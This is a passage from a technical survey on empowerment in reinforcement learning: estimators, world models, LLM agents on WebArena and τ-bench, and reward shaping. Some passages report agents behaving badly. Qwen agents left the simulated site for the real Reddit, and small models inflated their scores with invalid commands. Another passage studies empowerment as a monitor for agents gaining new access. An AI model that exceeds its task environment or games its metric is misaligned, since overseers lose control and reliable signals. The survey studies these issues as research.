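The test also favoured agreement. Every outcome was a possible goal, so no environment resembled the toggle board, and the person always chose the best action for the goal. Even so, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

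For deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for goal revelation, which requires only two numbers from interaction logs: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals an interaction satisfies on average, whether or not the person wanted them. With ten possible goals, an 80% success rate and two goals satisfied per interaction, goal revelation must be at least 1.2 bits. But the minimum is still 0.32 bits if people never attain their own goal and always satisfy two others, so anyone who uses it to monitor a system should also check the success rate.

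### Language-model agents

The comparisons so far have used small artificial environments. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether empowerment tracks success on realistic tasks, using language model agents that browse websites and operate software. If empowerment were a good guide to general ability, researchers could evaluate agents without writing and scoring a large set of tasks.

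Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's next action gives about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It is estimated from records of the agent's observations and actions, without task rewards. In the chain of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, it is closest to the information from a person's actual behaviour. That information doesn't guarantee that the person attains anything.

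Song and colleagues adapt a 2024 theoretical result by Myers and colleagues, which shows that effective empowerment sets a minimum for an agent's average reward. The result assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it tends to choose better actions more often. The reward also includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so a high minimum doesn't necessarily mean the agent succeeds at tasks.

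In their main test, Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. On the fourth, an online shop, they found no clear relationship. They suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse.

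The high correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four models per site, and they depend on rewarding speed. On the simulated Reddit site, o3 completed the most tasks, 17%, against 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini. But it had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three, at 0.39 bits, against 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

Some of the failures resemble the toggle board. On about 40% of its Reddit tasks, Qwen left the simulated site for external pages, including the real Reddit. This gave it varied outcomes and fairly high empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. Song and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen model on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. On airline tasks, larger models had both higher empowerment and higher rewards. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller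 models had higher empowerment. They invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, and their influence over those messages raised their estimated empowerment.

Song and colleagues also tested whether empowerment could be used to detect when an agent gains access to something important. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so agents had to find a username and password. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits for entering a valid password and −0.11 bits for an invalid one. The negative figure reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. The difference for usernames was not significant, perhaps because a username is useless without the password.

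The agents needed to log in to do their assigned work, so this experiment tested whether the estimate could detect new access, not whether it could distinguish legitimate access from misuse. The estimate detected new access without a list of actions to watch for, which could help people monitor agents in systems where they can't anticipate every route to greater control.

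## Estimating empowerment in a learned world model

An agent that knows the rules of a small world can calculate its empowerment exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show why this fails in larger worlds. The amount of computation is proportional to NᴷS², where N is the number of actions, K the number of steps and S the number of states. Every extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by N, and every state needs its own maximisation. With five actions and 400 states, NᴷS² is 500 million for five steps and about 1.6 trillion for ten. If each state is a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰, and no computer could finish the calculation.

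The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome, which a real agent has to learn. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) reviews the early attempts to get around these problems. In 2011 Jung, Polani and Stone learned the dynamics from data and replaced exact sums with random sampling, but they still needed a finite list of actions and very many samples. In 2013 Salge and colleagues treated the effects of small actions as linear, which gave them a formula for continuous actions, but they had to know the dynamics in advance. Most later methods train neural networks to estimate empowerment.

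### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende start from a fixed state and write the mutual information as

I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′),

where A is the sequence of actions and S′ the final state. H(A) is easy to calculate because the agent sets the probabilities of its own actions. H(A|S′) is hard, because it depends on p(a|s′), the true probability that the agent took actions a given that it ended in s′. They replace p(a|s′) with a decoder q(a|s′), a network that guesses the actions from the outcome. The argument, which Barber and Agakov had published about a decade earlier, has four steps:

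1. By definition, H(A|S′) = −𝔼 log₂ p(a|s′).
2. Replacing p with q inside the logarithm changes this average by a KL divergence, so H(A|S′) = −𝔼 log₂ q(a|s′) − 𝔼 D(p‖q).
3. A KL divergence is never negative, so H(A|S′) is at most −𝔼 log₂ q(a|s′).
4. Therefore I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + 𝔼 log₂ q(a|s′).

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. The gap between it and the true value equals the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the correct ones.

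In the earlier example with two actions, a always leads to state 1, while b leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The best mixture uses b 40% of the time, so H(A) is 0.971 bits. After state 2 the action must have been b, and after state 1 it was a with probability 0.75. A decoder with these probabilities gives a bound of 0.322 bits, which is the true empowerment. A decoder that assigns a and b equal probability after state 1 gives only 0.171 bits. One that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a after state 1 gives −0.37 bits, because b sometimes leads there and the log of its assigned probability, 0.01, is a large negative number.

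The agent can estimate the bound from experience, without knowing the probability of any transition. Belikov adds that guessing an action is usually easier than predicting a state. On a grid, only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but a predictor that doesn't know the move has to spread its forecast over four cells. A predictor that outputs a single bell curve would centre it between those cells, where the agent never goes.

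Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on past experience and raising the probability of action sequences that the decoder can identify from their outcomes. With a perfect decoder, these updates become the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. If the decoder is imperfect and actions are continuous, the action distribution can spread without limit, so they cap its entropy. They also train another network to output the empowerment of any state, which avoids a new maximisation each time.

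The method was tested in small rooms where empowerment could also be calculated exactly. Estimates made from images of a two-room environment had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact five-step values and an R² of 0.90. These figures suggest that the estimates ranked the cells correctly but were somewhat wrong in size. Such errors would hardly affect an agent that simply moves to the cell with the highest empowerment, but they matter when a designer adds empowerment to a task reward.

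### Sampling from a model

Mohamed and Rezende avoided learning a world model because accurate ones were hard to train in 2015. Karl and colleagues used one two years later. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn a model of the dynamics from recorded observations and actions.
2. Simulate the agent's policy in the model for T steps.
3. At each simulated state, draw a separate test action from a distribution ω, predict the next state s′, and calculate log q(a|s′,s) − log ω(a|s).
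4. Adjust q and ω to increase this number, and adjust the policy to reach states where it is high.

The policy chooses the agent's actions, while the test actions are used to measure what the agent could do. Because the model is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to an action would affect empowerment several steps later. The designer can also change T without estimating empowerment again.

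But the bound now applies to empowerment in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that two buttons lead to different rooms, a good decoder will give a bound of one bit. That bound is correct for the model, but it may overstate the agent's real empowerment by a full bit. Karl and colleagues state that their approach needs a high-quality model. When the agent acts, another network uses real observations to correct the estimate of the agent's current state, but this doesn't correct the model's mistakes about what the agent could do from there.

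### Gaussian channels and water-filling

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, replace the decoder with a formula. Their method, LatentGCE, assumes that the agent's actions have a linear effect on the outcome, plus noise that follows a bell curve:

outcome = G(s) × actions + noise.

The matrix G(s) describes how strongly actions in state s affect the outcome. Real dynamics are rarely linear in the actions, so one network compresses observations into short lists of numbers, another does the same for whole action sequences, and the linear relation has to hold only between these lists. A third network outputs G for each state. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the original observations and actions and in predicting the compressed outcome.

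A standard matrix calculation splits G into independent directions of control. Each has a gain, which is how far a unit of action moves the outcome. If gᵢ is the squared gain divided by the variance of the noise, and pᵢ the share of the action budget P spent on direction i, empowerment is

E(s) = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P.

The budget limits the average squared size of the actions. Without it, the agent could overcome any noise by pushing harder.

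For two directions with squared gains of 4 and 1, unit noise and a budget of 1, a procedure called water-filling gives the best split. The budget is like one unit of water poured into a tank whose floor has two levels, one for each direction, at heights 0.25 and 1. The surface settles at height h, where (h − 0.25) + (h − 1) = 1, so h is 1.125. The depths, 0.875 and 0.125, are the best shares of the budget.

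| Share for the strong direction | Share for the weak direction | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.16 |

With a budget below 0.75, the water would never reach the higher floor, and the agent would do best to ignore the weak direction.

LatentGCE avoids both problems that make the exact calculation impractical. It compresses a long action sequence into one short list of numbers, so the number of possible sequences no longer matters, and it needs only a quick search for the water level in each state. On a simulated pendulum, Zhao and colleagues found that estimates from LatentGCE and from Karl and colleagues' method resembled the reference solution, with high values near the upright position. Estimates from Mohamed and Rezende's method and two skill-discovery methods did not. However, the reference solution also comes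 from a linear approximation with Gaussian noise, so the test favours a method that makes the same assumption.

#### Sensitivity and planning

If the dynamics are known, the entries of G are derivatives that measure how much a small change in each action alters the later state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why empowered agents balance poles. Near the upright position, a small push has large effects later, so the gains are high. The paper's formula can also cover a sequence of later states, the change Turner and colleagues suggested for counting choices made along the way.

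*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the same calculation inside a receding-horizon planner. Older controllers measured the gains around a trajectory in which the agent did nothing, and then needed a separate rule for choosing an action. The planner instead generates many candidate plans, measures the gains along each one, and improves the plans with the highest empowerment. An ordinary planner can do this by using empowerment as the score for each plan.

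#### Where the noise comes from

Chung and colleagues add noise by hand to keep empowerment finite, and the amount affects the estimate. If the noise variance in the water-filling example were 0.01 instead of 1, the same two directions would give 6.66 bits.

A learned representation can have the same effect. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), an earlier version of the latent-channel approach, assumes unit noise in the compressed space. If training doubled every compressed coordinate, the squared gains would rise from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4, and the estimate would rise from 1.17 to 2.39 bits without any change in the world. Stretching every state equally would mostly preserve the ranking of states by empowerment. But if the encoder stretches some features more than others, the agent will prefer states where it controls those features.

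### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

Contrastive methods turn the estimate into a matching test. Collect K pairs, each consisting of an action (or skill) and the outcome it produced. Show a network one outcome and all K actions, and train it to pick the action that belongs with the outcome. The most common version, InfoNCE, estimates the mutual information as

log₂ K − average loss,

where the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the network gives to the correct match. A network that guesses at random has a loss of log₂ K and an estimate of zero.

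With four buttons that lead to four different states, each button appears in about 64 of 256 pairs. The network can't tell pairs with the same button apart, so its loss is about log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the estimate is 8 − 6 = 2 bits, which is correct.

The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With K = 256 samples, the ceiling is 8 bits. A state with a thousand distinguishable outcomes and one with a million would both score about 8, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the second. Each extra bit requires twice as many samples, so the estimate can't come close to the 300 bits of empowerment in a panel of 300 switches. But the ceiling also limits how much a single state can attract the agent, which may be useful if the high values are mistakes.

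*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses InfoNCE to estimate how much control a set of learned skills gives the agent from each state, and rewards a second policy for reaching states where the estimate is high.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) avoids this ceiling by classifying each pair separately as a true match or not. It trains one network that uses the state and action, and another that uses only the state. Together, their outputs measure how much more likely an outcome becomes once the action is known. A small third network predicts the average of this quantity for any state. However, the method learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't search for better actions, so it estimates the effective empowerment of whoever produced them.

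### Inside a Dreamer-style agent

A Dreamer-style agent practises on compressed states that its world model generates, so an empowerment reward has to score those states. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) added 24 intrinsic rewards to the third-generation Dreamer, including four based on empowerment. They trained each reward module on compressed states inferred from real experience, then used it to score imagined 15-step rollouts, and the actor learned to reach high scores. The reward affects the world model only by changing what experience the agent collects.

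| Variant | What it measures over one step |
|---|---|
| Effective | How much knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state |
| Potential | The capacity of a learned Gaussian channel, found by water-filling |
| Process | Information in a Gaussian channel under the actions the exploration policy already takes |
| Progress | The capacity now, minus the capacity according to a slowly updated copy |

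"Effective" and "Process" leave out the maximisation, so they can miss control that the policy doesn't use. All four cover only one step, so by themselves they wouldn't help the can-collecting robot anticipate a flat battery. The actor can still learn to avoid one, because it maximises the total score over many steps.

These rewards may overstate the agent's control because the reward module compares successive values of one part of the compressed state, the model's memory. Dreamer calculates the next memory from the current memory, the current compressed state and the action, so the new memory can contain a trace of the action even if the action changed nothing outside the agent. With a flat battery, trying to search and trying to recharge could produce two different memories and earn a reward of up to one bit. Every dead end would then seem to offer control, as it would for an agent that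 can sense a record of its own past actions. Training may remove useless traces, but nothing in the design guarantees it. This is an inference from the architecture, and Keller and colleagues don't measure the effect.

### What the representation counts as control

An agent can only count outcomes that its representation distinguishes. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study representations that an agent acquires by learning skills that maximise empowerment. They divide each state into features the agent can control, features it can't control but that affect what it can do, and irrelevant noise. For a sailing robot, these might be its position, the wind and the clouds.

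An agent can provably maximise empowerment while ignoring the clouds, because they carry no information about which skill it chose and reacting to them doesn't let it reach a wider range of positions. If the agent also learns the simplest policy and representation that maximise empowerment, its representation will leave the clouds out.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding noise to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and images of a kitchen. In all three, the learned representations varied roughly a thousand times more with the useful features than with the noise. A second agent earned more task reward using these representations than using the noisy observations.

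A representation can also discard too much. Standing at a locked door and standing at an open one may be equally easy to reach, so a representation that groups states by how the agent reached them would treat the two as the same, although the open door gives the agent more control. Conversely, two states may offer the same options but have different histories. In a small example, Bastankhah and colleagues forced the representation of outcomes to merge two such states. Measured empowerment at the starting state fell from one bit to zero, because those two states were the outcomes the agent could choose between. They prove that a representation of outcomes keeps every feature relevant to control if those features change deterministically and any two settings of them can be reached from a common state in the same number of steps. In general, even combining it with a representation of future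 options may not preserve all of these features.

A standard Dreamer agent has no such guarantee, because it learns its representation by reconstructing observations. Keller and colleagues also tried two world models that don't reconstruct images. In Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like game, the family of rewards that includes empowerment worked better with these models than with the standard one, while curiosity worked best with the standard one. The family has 11 members, most of which are skill-discovery methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on empowerment, but it does suggest that designers should choose the reward and the representation together.

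A more detailed sensor can give an agent less empowerment if it is less accurate. For example, a coarse sensor might read a dial as high or low and always be right, while a fine sensor distinguishes four positions but half the time reports one of the three wrong ones at random. An agent that can set the dial freely has one bit of empowerment with the coarse sensor and only 0.21 bits with the fine one.

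In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent should choose the level of detail in its model, since ordinary empowerment takes the representation as given. Their "representational empowerment" is the channel capacity between the edits an agent could make to its own model and the models that would result. To ignore edits that make no practical difference, they count only changes to the set of goals the agent can achieve.

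Dai and colleagues tested representational empowerment on 70 people who had to work out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. At each step, participants chose a coarse, medium or fine view, and finer views were noisier. They chose the medium view 43% of the time, and representational empowerment predicted these choices better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they changed. The result supports a distinction between controlling the world and choosing how to describe it. However, the researchers need a list of goals to make their measure practical, so an agent that used it would no longer be seeking control independently of any task.

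### Control that exists only in the model

A world model can predict control that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the can-collecting robot has rarely had a flat battery, and its model wrongly predicts that recharging still works in that state. The flat battery is then assigned one bit of empowerment, the same as a low battery, so the robot loses its reason to avoid a flat battery.

Such errors matter more when a planner uses the estimates, because it searches for the highest one. Suppose 100 states each have one bit of empowerment, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be about 2.25 bits on average, and the planner will go to that state even though it is no better than the others.

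Methods that use derivatives have a further weakness, because a model can predict outcomes accurately and still be wrong about how they respond to small changes. For example, if an action u has no effect but a model predicts a shift of 0.01 × sin(1000u), the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope at u = 0 is 10. With unit noise and a unit budget, the Gaussian formula would turn this slope into 3.33 bits of empowerment. The example is exaggerated, but it shows that testing a model's predictions isn't enough to validate its estimates of control. LatentGCE should be less vulnerable, since it fits G to the outcomes of many different action sequences.

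Experience may not correct these mistakes. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment doesn't have to use its options, so it may never find out that they don't exist, or, as with the flat battery, it would find out too late. By contrast, when curiosity leads an agent to a state because its model predicts badly there, the visit gives it data to improve the model.

This failure is inferred from how the methods work. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Keller and colleagues varied how long policies trained on a task inside a fixed world model before practising in the real environment. In a simulated walking task, more training inside the model improved performance both before and after real practice. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the initial score but made the policies worse at adapting to the real game. Increasing it to 500,000 updates made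 adaptation much worse still and did not improve the initial score further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policies became committed to the parts of the game that the model had learned. This shows that too much optimisation inside a model can do harm, but those policies were maximising a task reward, and nobody checked whether the model predicted control that the real environment does not allow.

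One possible safeguard is to train several models and average their predictions before calculating empowerment. Suppose one model predicts that a lever turns a lamp on and another predicts that it turns the lamp off. The lever scores one bit under each model, but zero under the averaged prediction, where it makes no difference. Averaging would remove control from the score where the models' predictions conflict, but it wouldn't correct errors they share. It would also lower the score of real control that the agent hasn't yet understood, making the agent even less inclined to explore.

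### Fine control over trivial details

An agent can also have control that is real but useless. Suppose a robot's camera shows its own large shadow and a small key. Moving the shadow changes thousands of pixels, while moving the key changes a few. If the compressed state reflects this, the squared gain might be 15 for the shadow and 1 for the key. With unit noise and a unit budget, a place where the robot can only move its shadow would score 2 bits, and a place where it can only move the key would score 0.5 bits, so the robot would choose the place with the shadow. Belikov notes that an agent can also score highly for varied next states without traveling widely, by switching among a few states in a small area.

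The designer has to remove the shadow from the representation, give it less weight, or specify which outcomes matter. The theorem about ignoring noise doesn't help because the robot does control its shadow, and better predictions don't help because even a perfect model would produce the same result.

There is evidence that this can happen, though not yet from a Dreamer-style agent. Ji and colleagues proved a result about nearly identical outcomes, and Song and colleagues found that error messages raised the scores of small language models in their tests. It is an inference that a reconstructed image would lead a robot to play with its shadow, but this requires only that the representation give more weight to what fills the picture than to what is useful.

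## Adding the bonus to a task: when it changes what the agent does in the end

An empowerment bonus can help an agent learn a task, but it can also change which behaviour is best once the agent has learned. Whether it does depends mostly on how the designer combines it with the task reward. The main options are to:

- use the bonus only while the agent explores, then train or plan for the task alone
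- add it to the task reward permanently, with a fixed weight
- add it once, as the value of the last state in a planning window
- maximise either empowerment or task reward while keeping the other above a minimum
- pay for changes in empowerment, using potential-based shaping.

### A robot that never delivers

Suppose a robot has carried a parcel to the right door. Handing it over gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the robot has no empowerment. Until then, the robot can move to any of four places at each step, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. The designer adds a bonus of β per bit at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

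Delivering now is worth 1. Waiting one step and then delivering is worth 2β + 0.99, so waiting gains 2β and loses 0.01 to discounting. If β is above 0.005, waiting is better, and since the robot faces the same choice at every step, it never delivers. At β = 0.01, waiting forever is worth 2β/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as delivering now.

The threshold is low because the robot collects the bonus at every step but the task reward only once. It falls further if the agent has a higher discount factor, because delaying the task reward then reduces its value less. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the threshold would be 0.0015.

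A receding-horizon planner that doesn't discount can postpone delivery at any positive β. If it looks ten steps ahead, delivering at once scores 1, while waiting nine steps and then delivering scores 1 + 18β. The planner chooses the second plan, waits one step and plans again with a new ten-step window, so it never delivers even though every plan ends with a delivery. A real deadline would prevent this, because the planner would eventually run out of time to wait.

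Other bonuses have had this effect in experiments. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trained an agent on Mountain Car, in which a car must roll back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. They added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley. The agent climbed higher early in training, but eventually learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus.

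### One equation for task and empowerment

A Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the reward now and the value of the next state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, derived one that includes both rewards. With logarithms to base 2, it is

V(s) = max 𝔼[αR(s,a) + β log₂(q(a|s′,s)/π(a|s)) + γV(s′)],

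where α and β are weights and the maximum is over the policy π and a decoder q, which guesses the action from its outcome. With the best decoder, the middle term averages β times the mutual information between the action and the next state. This is one-step effective empowerment, so the agent earns it only by varying its actions. If β is zero, the equation is the ordinary one for task reward. If α is zero, the agent maximises only its total empowerment over time.

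The best decoder and the best policy depend on each other, so Leibfried and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop alternates between updating the decoder and updating the policy, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the outer loop updates the state values. They prove that the optimal values are unique and that the method converges to them if the task rewards are bounded.

For the delivery robot, all five actions (four moves and delivery) have different outcomes, so the decoder is always right. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to 2 to the power of (αR + γV(s′))/β. With α = 1, this gives:

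| β | Chance of delivering at each step |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6% |
| 0.004 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

The threshold is now gradual instead of sharp, because the best policy always keeps some randomness. In a second design, Leibfried and colleagues first train a policy for empowerment alone and use it to calculate a fixed bonus for each state. A separate agent then maximises the task reward plus this bonus. This agent no longer has to vary its actions to earn the bonus, so the sharp threshold returns at 0.005.

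On simulated robots, both designs often improved early performance, but neither consistently outperformed soft actor-critic, an existing method with an entropy bonus, by the end of training. Leibfried and colleagues point out that a task may reward states with low empowerment, so the task reward and the empowerment bonus can conflict. They suggest changing the weights of the two during training.

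### Empowerment within the limits of a task

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, use a constraint instead of a sum. They define the goal-directed empowerment of a state as

max I(Aʰ; Sₜ₊ₕ | s), subject to 𝔼[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄(s).

Aʰ is a sequence of h actions. Q is the expected return if the agent carries out that sequence and then acts optimally, and Q̄(s) is a minimum that the designer sets for each state. This is ordinary h-step empowerment, except that the maximum covers only distributions over Aʰ whose average Q is at least Q̄(s).

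The calculation first solves the task to obtain Q, then runs a version of Blahut–Arimoto with an extra term that favours sequences with high Q. A multiplier on this term controls how strongly the task restricts the agent's choices.

Their tasks have no discounting, so suppose the delivery robot instead pays 0.01 for each step it waits. Delivering has a Q of 1, and each of the four moves has a Q of 0.99. Over one step, the minimum has the following effect:

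| Minimum expected return | Chance of delivering | Goal-directed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 2.32 |
| 0.995 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

The table shows how much empowerment the robot gives up by committing to the task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that keeping some empowerment is worth a loss of reward when goals change often and unexpectedly.

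The constraint doesn't guarantee the chosen return if the robot applies it repeatedly, because Q assumes optimal behaviour after the current action. A robot that delivers with 20% probability at every step waits four steps on average, for a return of 0.96, below the minimum of 0.99. A robot that always waited would also satisfy this minimum at every step, since each wait has a Q of 0.99, but it would never deliver.

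A designer can also reverse the constraint, so that the agent pursues its task while keeping its empowerment above a minimum, as in a safety filter. Any positive minimum would prevent the delivery robot from making its delivery, because the robot has no empowerment afterwards.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It is

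F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state. (The name has nothing to do with potential empowerment.) To use empowerment, the designer sets Φ(s) = βE(s). The agent then gains when its empowerment rises and pays when it falls. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses:

1. The total over T steps is [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …
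2. Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.
3. What remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
4. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. If it never ends, this term shrinks to zero as T grows.
5. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The delivery robot now gets −0.02β for each step of waiting and −2β for delivering. After discounting, these add up to −2β no matter when it delivers, so delivering at once is best at any β. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of transition bonus will preserve the optimal policy.

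The cancellation requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. True empowerment is zero at that point, but a neural network's estimate may not be, so the designer should set the estimate to zero.

The estimate also changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the terms still cancel if the agent values each state with the estimate it had when it visited that state. An agent that learns from stored experience can prevent the terms from cancelling by updating Φ(s′) but keeping the old value of Φ(s). It can instead recalculate both with the current estimate, but then its reward changes whenever the estimate does.

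#### The same optimum but different learning

Shaping can still make a task harder to learn. At β = 1, the delivery robot gets 1 − 2 = −1 for delivering and −0.02 for each step of waiting. Waiting is worse in the long run, but its discounted penalties take 69 steps to add up to more than 1. A robot that hasn't yet learned the long-run penalty may therefore avoid delivering.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in small grid worlds where the agent saw only nearby cells. In one, a strip of lava with a single gap lay between the agent and the goal. A potential based on the shortest path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance did not, and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into lava earned an immediate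 bonus. In 20 further runs, agents received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away again, and none of them learned the task.

In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues found that turning their bonus into potential-based shaping preserved the optimal policy but didn't help the agent learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training did help. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but made performance much less sensitive to the bonus's weight than ordinary shaping did. This lower sensitivity is useful for empowerment because permanently adding the bonus to the task reward can fail at a very small β.

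### What happens when planning stops early

A planner that looks H steps ahead usually stops before the episode ends. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives its return under potential-based shaping as the task reward plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The planner can't change Φ(s₀) but can choose the last state, s_H, so using empowerment as Φ has exactly the same effect as adding a discounted empowerment bonus for that state.

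The planner can correct for this by valuing the last state at V(s_H) − Φ(s_H), where V is its value for the task alone. The two potentials at step H cancel, leaving the task reward plus γᴴV(s_H), minus a constant.

Suppose the delivery robot plans ten steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99. In one case it is already at the door. In the other, it is in an open area where it has 2 bits of empowerment, and the door is 15 steps away along a corridor where it has only 1 bit. The table shows when it keeps putting off the task:

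| Value added for the last state | At the door | Before the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | β above 0.55 | Any positive β |
| Task value | β above 0.053 | β above 0.091 |
| Task value minus potential | Never | Never |

Without the added task value, the robot's plans from the open area don't account for the delivery, so empowerment alone determines where it goes. At the door, adding the task value lowers the threshold, because the plan to wait now includes the value of a later delivery.

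A critic trained on the shaped reward learns the corrected value automatically, if it is accurate. Dreamer relies on this because it trains on 16-step rollouts, and at its discount factor of 0.997, about 95% of the last potential remains after 16 steps. If a designer adds shaping but keeps a critic trained only on the task reward, the agent again prefers rollouts that end with high empowerment.

Real episodes with a time limit have a similar problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stopped episodes after 324 steps, when discounting had reduced the leftover potential to about 4% of its original size. A designer could instead set the final potential to zero, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that fails to reach it then has the same return. A planner that compares whole plans would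 get no guidance from the bonus.

The leftover potential can be useful if it reflects the task reward available beyond the window. According to *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018), an agent can plan over a shorter horizon with little loss if the potential is close to the optimal value of each state. Empowerment doesn't generally meet this condition. The delivery robot's empowerment is zero once it succeeds, and is lower in the corridor it has to go through than in the open area.

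### Correcting intrinsic rewards afterwards

Potential-based shaping changes how the agent earns the bonus at each step. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect an intrinsic reward in its usual form, then subtract the total at the end of the episode. In a more general version, they subtract each reward after a chosen delay. They prove this preserves the optimal policy as long as each intrinsic reward doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

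They name empowerment as the main example that fails this condition, because it concerns future actions. This objection seems too broad. The actions in the definition of potential empowerment are hypothetical, so if the world model is fixed, the current state determines the value whatever the agent does next. The objection does apply to estimates of effective empowerment that depend on what the agent does next.

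Waiting to subtract a bonus causes a practical problem, because the amount subtracted must grow with the delay to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a novelty bonus in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). When they subtracted all the bonuses at the end of the episode, the agent never earned any task reward. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better, but still did worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected.

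They also tried fading the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Performance was good at first but fell sharply as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Removing a bonus leaves the agent with the right objective, but it may not have learned enough to achieve it. A delivery robot trained with a high β might never have delivered a parcel by the time the bonus disappears, so it wouldn't know how much reward a delivery brings.

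Their own method corrects the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best. If the task critic rates an action as worse than the current policy, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the critic rates the action as at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the action also looks at least as good overall. Once the critic had learned that waiting delays the reward for delivery, the method would remove the delivery robot's incentive to wait.

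A version that phased in the correction during training outperformed the uncorrected novelty bonus. The guarantee depends on accurate value estimates and on training that settles on a stable policy, so it offers little protection while the critic's estimates are still wrong. The experiment didn't test an empowerment bonus.

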